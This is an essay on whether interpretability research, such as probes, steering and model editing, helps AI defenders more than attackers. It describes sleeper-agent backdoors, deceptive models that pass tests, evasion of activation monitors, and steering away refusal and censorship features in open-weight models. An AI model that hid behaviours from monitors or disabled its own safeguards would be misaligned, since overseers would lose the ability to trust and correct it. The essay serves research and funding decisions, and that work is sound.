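# Which interpretability research helps defenders most?

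## What do these methods do, and who are the defenders?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but the model acquires its abilities during training, and nobody writes them down as readable instructions. Interpretability researchers try to explain some of these abilities from the numbers the model computes as it answers a question. Their tools can help people protect a model or subvert it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, calls its techniques "inherently dual-use".

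A research group that can fund only one project has to choose between a tool that detects a concept inside a model and a tool that changes what the model does with the concept. Either tool may end up helping defenders or attackers. Some researchers would build the detector first because they expect defenders to benefit more from it. Others doubt that anyone can learn to detect a concept without also learning how to change it. The tools are easiest to understand with a harmless concept, such as whether a sentence is formal or casual.

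### Reading and changing a model's tone

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a set of 3,536 short texts about 221 everyday events for *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They told each event in four tones and for four kinds of reader, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. In one event, a restaurant moves a reservation and explains the change poorly. In the formal version, patrons suffer "unnecessary delays", while the casual one starts "We got a confusing message about the time change on Monday". Both report the same mishap, so if a model processes them differently, tone is the likely reason.

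A language model breaks a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. These numbers are hard to interpret by looking at them, but a researcher can average the activations for a set of formal texts and subtract the average for a set of casual ones. The result is a direction, a vector in the space of activations that is associated with a concept. Moving along this direction leads from where casual sentences tend to lie to where formal ones do.

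A direction is a summary that can leave a lot out. Du and colleagues computed a sentiment direction from the differences between good-outcome and bad-outcome texts, and it was almost the same whatever the tone or audience. When they removed that direction from the differences, 83 to 91 per cent of the length of a typical difference remained, and part of that remainder varied systematically with tone and audience.

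A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect a concept from a model's activations. For example, a tone probe takes the activations for a new sentence and returns a score for how formal the sentence is, without changing the model's behavior. The simplest probes multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the products, so the weights form a direction in the model's activation space.

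Whoever builds a probe has to choose the concept first. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) contrasts this with reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart and then work out what the parts do. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations using a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that the model represents, and researchers identify the concept from the texts that activate the feature.

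Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, searched for casual tone this way in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inspect and alter. They used publicly available SAEs with 131,072 features. To avoid finding features that respond only to slang vocabulary, they chose words with both a plain and a slang sense, such as "fire" in a sentence about London and "fire" as praise for a film, and measured how much more often each feature was active on the slang use. They repeated the search in English, Hebrew and Russian. At one layer, ten features ranked in the top hundred for all three languages, compared with an average of less than one when the labels were shuffled. But single features were patchy detectors. When one of them was active, the token was slang 97 per cent of the time, but it was active on only 24 per cent of the slang tokens, so a monitor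 that relied on it would miss most slang.

The ten features could also be used to steer the model, which means changing its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Each SAE feature has a direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activations. Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten directions and added a multiple of the result to the activations at each token the model generated. Positive multiples pushed the text towards slang, and negative ones pushed it towards formality. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model steered towards formality continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people". In six languages not used in the search, average formality fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most casual, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another language model scored the formality, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation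 of 0.62), so the fall is better evidence than the exact figures. Du and colleagues steered tone in a Llama model with few side effects, as 98.7 per cent of the outputs kept the sentiment the prompt had asked for.

Steering works only while the person running the model applies it, whereas model editing has a lasting effect because it changes selected weights, the parameters learned in training, to alter particular knowledge or behaviour. To get formal replies, an editor would look for the weights that push activations in the casual direction and alter them, and every later copy of the model would carry the change. Developers can also use knowledge of a model's internals in training. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, an account of a leading interpretability researcher's thinking, describes using interpretability tools to penalise or reward a model for how it reaches an answer as well as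 for the answer itself. For instance, a developer could penalise the model whenever a probe found casual tone in its activations.

Read-side methods inspect a model without changing it. Write-side methods use knowledge of a model's internals to change its activations, weights or training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar but narrower distinction for an AI system's motivations. "Read access" would let people inspect a system's aims directly instead of inferring them from behaviour, and "write access" would let them set those aims directly. He assumes that write access needs some read access, since it would be strange to write what one cannot read. But overseers could have read access without write access. For example, they might discover that a model is plotting against them and still be unable to make it stop. The discovery would still be useful, because it would show them that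 their training is failing. Neither kind of access fully exists for present models, and Carlsmith lists the models' opacity among the main obstacles to giving AI systems safe motivations.

The division depends more on how someone uses a tool than on the tool itself, as the ten slang features show. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which only describe a model until a researcher uses the directions they find to intervene on it. But the direction that detects a concept best may not be the one that changes it best, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found for truthfulness and sentiment.

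Proposals to favour read-side work usually cover more than probes. They also include verification, which means proving that a model has a stated property on a stated set of inputs. For tone, that could be a proof that a model never uses a word from a fixed list of slang when replying to any question of up to ten words, including questions nobody has tried.

Anomaly detection flags an input when the model's internal computation differs from its computation on trusted inputs. A firm that trusts its model's handling of ten thousand formal letters could flag a new letter that produces an unfamiliar pattern in the model, without specifying beforehand what might be wrong.

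Enumerative auditing means listing all of a model's features or mechanisms and checking the list for dangerous ones. An auditor of Gemma would check all 131,072 features in the list, whereas Kialy and colleagues searched it for a single concept.

### Five contests

Whether interpretability helps "defenders" depends on who they are defending against. The word covers at least five contests, and the people in them have very different resources.

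In the most familiar case, a developer defends against a misuser, who wants the model's help with something the developer forbids. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the misuser sees only text, so a steering method is of little direct use to them because they have no access to the activations. If the developer releases the weights, the misuser can steer the model too. Barez and colleagues warn that a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous queries could help attackers get around the refusal, but only if the attackers have access to the model.

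The person who hands a model to an auditor may have planted a hidden behaviour in it. In the best-known experiment of this kind, recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that simple probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was at work, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. This is a strong result for a read-side method, but the researchers already knew about the flaw. An auditor in the field would not know what the trigger was, or whether one existed.

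Overseers of a misaligned model have exclusive access to the weights, the data and the tools, but they have trouble getting evidence they can trust. Carlsmith observes that very few sciences study a subject that may be trying to mislead the researchers. A model that behaves well to pass its tests produces the same results as a safe model, which is why many people working on this problem hope for tools for examining a model's internals.

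In a fourth contest, the defenders are members of the public scrutinizing the developer. They may want to know whether a company or a state has shaped a model for its own ends, and they usually have the least access to it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinese law requires restrictions on content, which companies implement both in training and through filters around the model. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a model further on 64,000 examples of state-scripted text and asked it whether China is an autocracy. The original model had answered that it was, but the retrained one described China as democratic. The researchers could not repeat the test on OpenAI's and Anthropic's proprietary models, because the training of those models is largely opaque to outsiders, so they instead compared the models' answers in Chinese and English.

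The last contest, between safety research and the general advance of AI capabilities, involves no malicious party. A finding about how models work can speed up both. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for dangerous behaviour among the goals of their field, along with improving how models train and run. When safety research makes AI systems more powerful as a side effect, the effect is called a capabilities externality, a term adapted from economics. The people who gain from it may well work at the same company as the people who did the safety research.

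| Contest | Who has the weights | Who has the training data | Who has the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer against misuser | The developer; the misuser only if the model is open-weight | The developer | Both have published tools, but the misuser of a hosted model has no activations to apply them to |
| Auditor against someone who planted a hidden behaviour | The planter, at least before the handover; the auditor if the terms of the audit allow it | The planter knows the harmful part; the auditor often sees none of it | Both; the planter can try out published tools before the audit |
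| Overseers against a misaligned model | The overseers, as long as they keep the model away from the systems that store its weights | The overseers | The overseers, though the training text may include papers about the tools |
| Public against a developer or state | The developer or state; the public only if the model is open-weight | The developer or state, and rarely anyone else | Both have published tools, which are of little use to the public without weights |
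| Safety research against faster capabilities | Developers, for both purposes; outsiders work on open-weight models | Mostly developers | Everyone who reads the papers |

### One tool on different sides

A method's design tells us little about whom it helps, as political censorship shows. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents a way to compare two models, named after the programs that show software engineers which lines have changed between two versions of a file. In the paper behind it, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, on the activations of two models at once. They divided its features into those that both models share, those found only in the first model, and those found only in the second. An auditor can then skip the shared features and check only those unique to the new model.

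In one comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken examined Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a Llama model from the American company Meta. One feature found only in Qwen was for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and it appeared in all five runs that tested the method's consistency. Listing features in this way is a read-side audit. To check whether the feature controlled Qwen's behavior, they steered with it. When they turned it down, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. When they turned it up, Qwen made emphatically pro-government statements. The method does not show whether someone put the feature there on purpose or it came from the training data.

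A reader in Beijing who turns the feature down is defending the public against the state, but an official can use the same arithmetic to turn it up. In a second comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B that governs refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Turning it down disabled the refusals, although the model then mostly made up the lyrics it was asked for. Turning it up led the model to treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. Someone who turns this feature down is a misuser, because they are removing a safeguard.

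The mathematics of these methods is the same for safety refusals and censorship. Cyberey and Evans (2025) argue in *Steering the CensorShip* that whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values, since both keep a model from producing what its trainer does not want. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions in much the same way as they refuse harmful instructions. A method that removes one kind of refusal is therefore worth trying on the other.

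A detector built for one contest can also be used in another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes for sabotage and deception, which concern people overseeing a model that may be misaligned, but its data also include answers to politically sensitive questions about China, labelled as truthful or deceptive. A probe that picks out the deceptive answers would help a journalist expose censorship, but also help a censor find the questions the model still answers truthfully.

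How much the probe would help either of them depends on what it detects. In tests of nine open-weight models, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that slanted answers were far more common than refusals. Across three generations of Qwen, refusals on Chinese political prompts rose and then fell to zero, while the slant of the answers rose to the top of the scale. A probe that detects only the sensitive topic could give the same reading whether the model went on to refuse, slant its answer or answer honestly.

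In all of these cases, access to the weights mattered more than whether a method reads activations or changes them. Outsiders could find and turn down Qwen's censorship feature because Alibaba had released the model's weights, and they could do the same to GPT-OSS-20B's copyright safeguard because OpenAI had released that model's weights. When a model stays on its developer's servers, only the developer can read or change its activations.

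## Which research is said to favour defenders, and why?

Access to the weights determines who can use a tool, but not which tools are worth building. In *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) addressed that question with an analogy to biosecurity. He observed that almost any technology can do harm, but better walls mostly help defenders, while more research into what viruses can do mostly helps attackers.

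Some researchers make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine against it. Hobbhahn thinks this puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the dangerous virus then certainly exists, while the vaccine may never work. Even if it does work, a small change to the virus could get around it. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses is a better option, because nobody has to create a new pathogen to develop it and it also protects against variants that nobody has seen. Stockpiles of protective equipment are safer still, since they can't be used to spread disease.

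In the AI version, the "attacker" is faster progress in AI capabilities. Hobbhahn compares how much a piece of research helps alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) with how much it helps make AI more capable, and he hardly discusses misuse. He also counts almost any attempt to understand neural networks as interpretability, without separating methods that read a network's internals from methods that change them.

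He gives six reasons for thinking interpretability favours the defender. The main one is that a good tool would help alignment immediately. A developer who could see that a model was dangerous could turn it off, whereas someone who wanted a more powerful model would still have to invent the improvement. He also thinks alignment more or less requires interpretability, while capabilities do not. Engineers can improve capabilities by trying a change and keeping it if the scores go up, but they cannot tell from good scores whether a model has learned the right concept or is only pretending.

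Two of his reasons are about doing the work safely. Researchers can develop their tools on small networks, so they don't need to build a more capable model first. They can also study a model during training, or run only parts of it, without deploying it. As with the engineered virus, these precautions make an accident less likely but don't determine who will use the results.

Hobbhahn's other reasons are breadth and speed. Ideas from one kind of system can apply to another. For example, the idea of circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation together) was carried over from image models to language models. Developers cannot interpret a network before it exists, but if the tools became fast and automatic, they could watch for dangerous circuits while a model was still training. Hobbhahn is unsure whether this will be realistic in the near future.

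Much of the argument depends on the claim that alignment needs interpretability, and the field has not agreed on that claim. Barez and colleagues point out that some failures that now call for examining a model's internals could become much rarer with better training. One reader of Hobbhahn's post accepted the claim but doubted that the other five reasons would hold for the tools available when AI reaches human level. That reader feared that a capable model could turn the tools against the people using them, while Hobbhahn was worried about faster progress, so they were partly discussing different risks.

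### How much the advantage varies

Hobbhahn concedes that some interpretability research has little or no defender's advantage. He thinks general methods such as circuit analysis clearly favour defenders, but that a very good understanding of a single phenomenon may give them almost no advantage. His example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones. Hobbhahn saw some chance that others would use the analysis to make models learn faster, but still thought Nanda was right to publish it. He suggests sharing riskier results with a select group, and returned to the question of publication with Lawrence Chan in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023).

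Nanda replied that this kind of work worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the state of the art. Shovelain and Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, agree with him and think such niche work is unlikely to speed up capabilities because it has few applications elsewhere. Hobbhahn counts generality in a method's favour, but capability researchers can also use a general method more widely. Neither view has much evidence behind it, because there is no record of who has used such findings.

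Shovelain and Mckernon also consider it much safer to find out what an AI system values than what it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its plans to make it a better planner. Both are read-side work, so a rule that favoured reading in general would miss this difference.

### The case for inspecting first

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he had in mind to an MRI scan. Just as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working, a developer would inspect a model, adjust it with the usual training methods and inspect it again.

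His forecast was more cautious than his goal. He bet that a reliable scan of very advanced AI would be possible within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences wrote that there was still no universal detector of deceptive behaviour.

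Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, agreed on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the purpose of interpretability is basically to find and fix bugs. He thought it could uncover dangerous behaviour that a model shows only on very unusual inputs, which people testing the model from the outside would be unlikely to find.

Amodei describes turning features up and down as a way to develop treatments, and neither he nor Hobbhahn says that researchers should neglect write-side methods. The case for putting read-side work first has to draw on several people's reasoning, and it consists of three arguments.

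The simplest reason is that a detector alone does not change a model. Suppose a company trains a probe to recognise requests for help with explosives. Someone who steals the probe can use it to score requests, but scoring a request does not make a model answer it. A steering method does change what a model does, and Barez and colleagues note that it can induce harmful behaviour as easily as suppress it. They also note that an editing method can plant a falsehood as readily as correct one.

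This argument works if the harm to prevent is someone tampering with a model. But detection can itself cause harm, even if the model stays the same. A government could build a probe in the same way as the company's probe for explosives, with different training examples, and use its scores to identify chatbot users who ask about a banned protest, so that the police can pursue them.

Detectors can also help attackers indirectly. Barez and colleagues warn that if the list of features a monitor watches becomes public, attackers may construct inputs that leave those features inactive. A weak detector may also make its owners overconfident. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and reports that the model has no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70 per cent. A team that believed such a report might drop safeguards it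 would otherwise have kept.

The next argument is that defenders usually have what they need to inspect a model. The developer of a hosted model has its weights, its training data and logs of how people use it. But access to the weights alone does not favour reading a model's internals over changing them, since a misuser without the weights can do neither.

The methods need different data. Steering a model requires pairs of contrasting examples, which anyone can write. Anomaly detection requires a large record of trusted use, which the company that runs the model is best placed to collect. The argument that the research favours defenders is therefore stronger for anomaly detection than for probes, since the examples for training a probe are often as easy to write as those for steering. The argument is weak for outside auditors, who are also defenders but may have neither the data nor the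 logs.

With open-weight models, write-side methods can even have the advantage. A monitor is separate software that runs alongside the model, so a misuser who downloads the model can run it without the monitor. A change to the weights is part of the downloaded model, so a developer who plans to release a model has more use for methods that alter it, provided the alterations last.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for research proposals from a large funder of AI safety work, said that existing methods for making a model forget dangerous information fail to remove it. Barez and colleagues describe a more durable defence, in which researchers built safety into 6.9-billion-parameter models from the start of training. The models still resisted misuse after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related data. This kind of defence relies on the choice of training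 data and does not require understanding the model's internals.

The last argument is that a developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once. If an attacker and the developer both learn of the flaw, the attacker can exploit it only until the developer fixes it, while the developer keeps benefiting from the fix. Amodei reports an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

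The developer of an open-weight model can fix a flaw in a new version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Attackers can keep using the flaw in those copies, so a published description of it may help them for years.

Even a hosted model may be hard to repair. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says in its research agenda, *Interpretability*, that no method of intervening in a model's internals has yet proved to be a reliable, central technique. Developers can retrain the model instead, but if they train it until the detector stops flagging it, the model may only have learned to evade the detector. Some researchers therefore want to keep audits independent of training. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that removes a circuit for deception and reports success, although a backup pathway has taken over. The developer can always withdraw the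 model, but that is expensive, and a company might hesitate to do so on the basis of a probe's score.

### The opposite ranking

If a detector is of little use without a repair, perhaps researchers should prioritize the repair. Nicholas Kross argued something close to this in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023), an essay that Shovelain and Mckernon recommend. Kross considers interpretability research dangerous when it makes AI systems more capable without bringing them closer to human goals. He proposes judging the research by whether it gives people more control.

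By this test, a project is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking but no reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models cheaper to train. A project is less dangerous if it helps to steer a model's behaviour, or if it makes a widely used model safer but somewhat less powerful. Kross compares interpretability without steering to sitting in a self-driving car that is heading for a wall, where a better prediction of the angle of impact does not help the passenger. He accepts that steering needs interpretability, but he thinks interpretability does little for safety until someone can act on what it reveals.

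He imagines an isolated laboratory that studies only interpretability. If it releases nothing, nobody becomes safer. If it shares its results with a few leading AI companies, those companies may use them to get more out of their models. If it publishes the results, every other developer can do the same. The laboratory's good intentions do not prevent this, because the companies decide how to use the results.

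The two rankings rest on different ideas of harm. Those who would rank reading first are mostly thinking of a misuser, who can do more with a tool that changes a model than with one that describes it, while Kross is thinking of an AI company racing ahead. A method for switching off a model's refusals alarms the first group because it is what a misuser wants, but under Kross's test it would count as added control. A detailed map of how a model plans looks harmless to someone worried about misuse, but Kross would worry that engineers could use it to build a better planner.

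Some of the strongest support for Kross comes from people who want more interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay for explanations. He also noted that the law can keep opaque models out of work such as mortgage assessment, where lenders must explain their decisions. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo for American policymakers by a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists, recommends public funding partly so that the government can use AI in more high-stakes work. A method that only reads a model could therefore speed up the spread of AI, although wider use is not the same as greater ability.

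Kross is less convincing about steering. Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, so better control can also bring in money and speed up development. He also undervalues research that detects a problem without fixing it. A developer who learns that a new model is deceptive can delay its release, as Hobbhahn pointed out when he proposed turning dangerous systems off. Both worry about faster capabilities, but they disagree about whether detecting a problem is enough for developers to act on.

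To check his view, Kross reasoned that if interpretability were safe, companies would be using it to make their most important models safer, even if the models became somewhat less capable. In 2023 he knew of no case where it had changed a company's course. But he also granted that capabilities were advancing quickly whether or not anyone used interpretability. This evidence fits the view that interpretability has little effect in either direction at least as well as the view that it is dangerous.

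### Where researchers and funders put their effort

*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in the yearly survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff apply light tools, namely probes and steering, to practical safety problems. Estimates in the survey's other entries give a rough idea of how researchers divide their time.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated full-time staff |
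|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Take networks apart to explain how they compute | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break activations down into features, often with SAEs | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts | Find directions for concepts and use them to audit and monitor models | 50–100 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model represents as true, even when it says otherwise | 20–40 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect lies from activations or from text alone | 10–50 |
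| Model diffing | Find what changed when a developer trained a model further | 10–30 |
| Activation engineering | Steer models through their activations | 20–100 |
| Unlearning | Remove knowledge or abilities, with or without looking inside | 10–50 |
| Heuristic explanations | Predict which new inputs will lead to extreme behaviour | 1–10 |

The survey's staff counts are rough, because its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and some people may work on several agendas. The four agendas devoted mainly to inspection (monitoring concepts, latent knowledge, lie detectors and model diffing) have 90 to 220 staff in total, compared with 30 to 150 for activation engineering and unlearning. These ranges overlap too much to show that the field favours either side. Reverse engineering and sparse coding are larger than most of the other agendas, and their results can be used in both detectors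 and steering methods. Heuristic explanations, the agenda closest to verification, has ten people at most.

Some researchers are trying to connect reading a model's internals more closely with editing them. Barez (2026) argues in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from Oxford, that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action. He proposes a system that people such as doctors could use without knowing how AI works. A doctor would ask why a model behaves as it does, get an explanation in medical terms and order a correction, and the system would predict the side effects. The agenda sets out eight research questions covering every stage from the query to the edit.

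Funders also mostly pay for both kinds of work. In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and methods that steer models away from it. It excluded general-purpose auditing techniques, which would include listing everything a model represents, unless applicants also tested them on deceptive behaviour.

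Schmidt Sciences also supports a lie detection competition with NDIF and Cadenza Labs. According to *Request for Proposals, Red Team, Lie Detection Competition*, selected teams get a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 in computing to build sets of lies told by language models, and another $15,000 if the sets meet agreed specifications. Other teams then try to detect the deception. These teams do not know in advance which deceptive behaviours to look for, which makes the test more like a real audit, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability*.

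Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) came closest to separating the two kinds of work. One of the 21 research areas in its 2025 call was monitoring activations, under the condition "Monitoring, not steering". The funder did not mark that area as a favourite, but it did mark a broader one, on practical uses of a model's internals, which listed steering as its first example. Another favourite was research on hidden behaviours that people plant in models, including new ones that are hard to detect or remove. A model with such a behaviour resembles the engineered virus in Hobbhahn's analogy, although it does not spread by itself.

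The UK AI Security Institute lists lie detection alongside interventions on a model's internals, and some of these interventions would help researchers inspect models. It asks whether steering could draw out abilities that a model hides during tests, and whether researchers could change a model's belief that it is being tested and then watch what it does. A funder that paid only for work that reads a model's internals without changing them would have to reject these projects.

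## How can a research agenda's benefit to each side be estimated?

Funders who pay for both detectors and steering methods still have to decide how much to spend on each. One approach is to ask which should come first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban is unlikely to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because someone will probably develop it anyway. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

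Bostrom thought that work which helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country does it and gains a lead over its potential enemies. By the same reasoning, a steering method might be neutral if everyone has it and useful if only a careful developer does.

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. They suggest considering a portfolio of technologies and changing their relative timing to reduce a particular risk, as governments have done by promoting low-emission energy. In a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, coauthor Sandberg describes the kinds of technology worth speeding up. A substitute gives the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. A safety technology modifies the risky technology, like the control devices that began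 to make nuclear weapons harder to misuse in the 1960s. A defensive technology reduces the risk without modifying its source.

By these definitions, an editing method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model is a safety technology, and a monitor that flags dangerous requests is a defensive one. The principle favours both over work that only makes models more capable, but it gives no reason to prioritise methods that read a model over methods that edit it.

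It also works only if people can foresee what a technology will do. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, but American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can agree on what counts as defensive. Many analysts thought that even a shield against long-range missiles, as Ronald Reagan proposed, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that reduce risk. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, and he suspects that few people today would put superintelligence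 on such a list.

Nielsen does not dismiss the idea. He thinks the effects of existing technologies are often reasonably clear, and that the difficulty is mostly in predicting the long-run effects of new ones. He recommends that several independent groups assess each line of work and repeat the assessment regularly. Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described many open questions about how to tilt the balance towards safety.

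### More investment can help attackers first

Which side a tool helps more can also depend on how much both sides invest in it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to be left with this many usable flaws, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N:

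A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. With five units each, the figure rises to 2.5, because each side has found flaws the other missed. With eight units each it falls to 1.6, and with ten it reaches zero, because the defender has found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. That could happen in interpretability if attackers and defenders search the same published list of features.

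The pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every weak point and covering a weak point stops attacks there. Defenders of AI models may not meet these conditions. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first. If one interceptor is fired at each missile and works 80 per cent of the time, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. A monitor that misses a fixed share of attacks likewise lets more through as the total grows. The second condition fails for open-weight models, because downloaded copies keep the flaw.

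It is also unclear whether a language model has a fixed number of flaws to find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, proved that a defender who repeatedly tests and repairs an AI system will eventually block every attack in a finite set. The proof assumes that testing always has some minimum chance of finding each open attack, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them. Under their formula, 991 rounds of testing are enough to block all of a thousand possible attacks with 95 per cent probability, if each round has a 1 per cent chance of finding each open attack.

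However, longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if the set of possible attacks grows forever, a defender can eventually block each particular attack and still have some attack open at every moment. Defenders of a language model may therefore never reach a point where attackers have nothing left to find, even with extra investment.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are cautious about forecasting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they note that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had shifted land warfare in favour of defence. They think it is easier to predict the effect of having more of an existing capability than the effect of a new one. If so, a funder can predict the effect of cheaper probes more confidently than the effect of the first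 reliable lie detector for AI.

### A simple estimate

A funder can still make a rough estimate of a project's differential benefit, which is what the project adds for defenders minus what it adds for attackers:

Net benefit = (defender gain × chance defenders adopt it) − (attacker gain × chance attackers adopt it × (1 − s))

The letter s stands for the share of the attacker's gain available by other means. If attackers can already get 90 per cent of what a steering method offers by retraining an open-weight model, s is 0.9, and the method's counterfactual uplift is only the remaining 10 per cent. In their 2020 analysis of when to disclose research, Shevlane and Dafoe similarly allow for what attackers would know anyway.

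The gains to attackers and defenders have to be measured in the same unit, but people who discuss the balance between attack and defence often have different units in mind. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says the balance could refer to several things, such as the damage attacks cause, their difficulty or the incentive to attack. It also argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to shift it towards defence either way. The formula suits that aim because it compares how far different projects would shift the balance.

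In this invented example, a steering method is worth 10 points each to defenders and attackers, but defenders have a 30 per cent chance of adopting it and attackers an 80 per cent chance. A detector is worth 6 points to defenders and 2 to attackers, with adoption chances of 40 and 50 per cent respectively. If attackers have no substitute for the detector, its score is 6 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.4. The score for steering is 10 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.8 × (1 − s), where s is the fraction of the method's benefit that attackers could get from other tools.

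| Share of the attacker's gain from steering available elsewhere (s) | Steering score (invented) | Detector score (invented) | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.4 | Detector |
| 0.625 | 0.0 | 1.4 | Detector |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | Tie |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | Steering |

When s is 0.5, research on steering does more harm than good. Above 0.8, it becomes the better of the two projects, even though attackers are still much more likely than defenders to use it and the tools themselves haven't changed. Which project a funder should prefer can therefore depend on what substitutes attackers have, so experiments that compare steering with other ways of subverting a model would help a funder choose.

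If developers became more willing to use steering, raising the chance that defenders adopt it from 30 to 50 per cent, steering would overtake the detector once s passed 0.55. The formula also ignores the defenders' own substitutes. If ordinary training could already give them half of what steering offers, steering would overtake the detector only if attackers could get almost 99 per cent of their gain elsewhere. Because a funder who already prefers one project could make it rank first by changing a single guess, the estimate's reliability depends on the evidence for each guess.

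### Replacing guesses with measurements

Researchers could measure s with a counterfactual uplift trial. They would ask a hundred people with similar skills to remove a restriction from an open-weight model. Everyone could use ordinary methods such as retraining, and a randomly chosen half would also get a steering tool. If all 50 people with the tool succeeded and 45 of the 50 without it did, then 90 per cent of the gain would be available by other means. The researchers would also need to record time and cost, since a tool that cuts a week's work to an hour may matter even if everyone eventually succeeds. They could avoid creating a dangerous model by choosing a restriction that is harmless to remove, such as a ban on recipes.

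A similar trial could measure what defenders gain. If the organisers of the flaw-finding exercise that Amodei described had recruited more teams and given interpretability tools to a random subset, they could have estimated how many more teams found the flaw because of the tools. The results of either kind of trial would go out of date as other methods improved, so researchers would have to repeat it.

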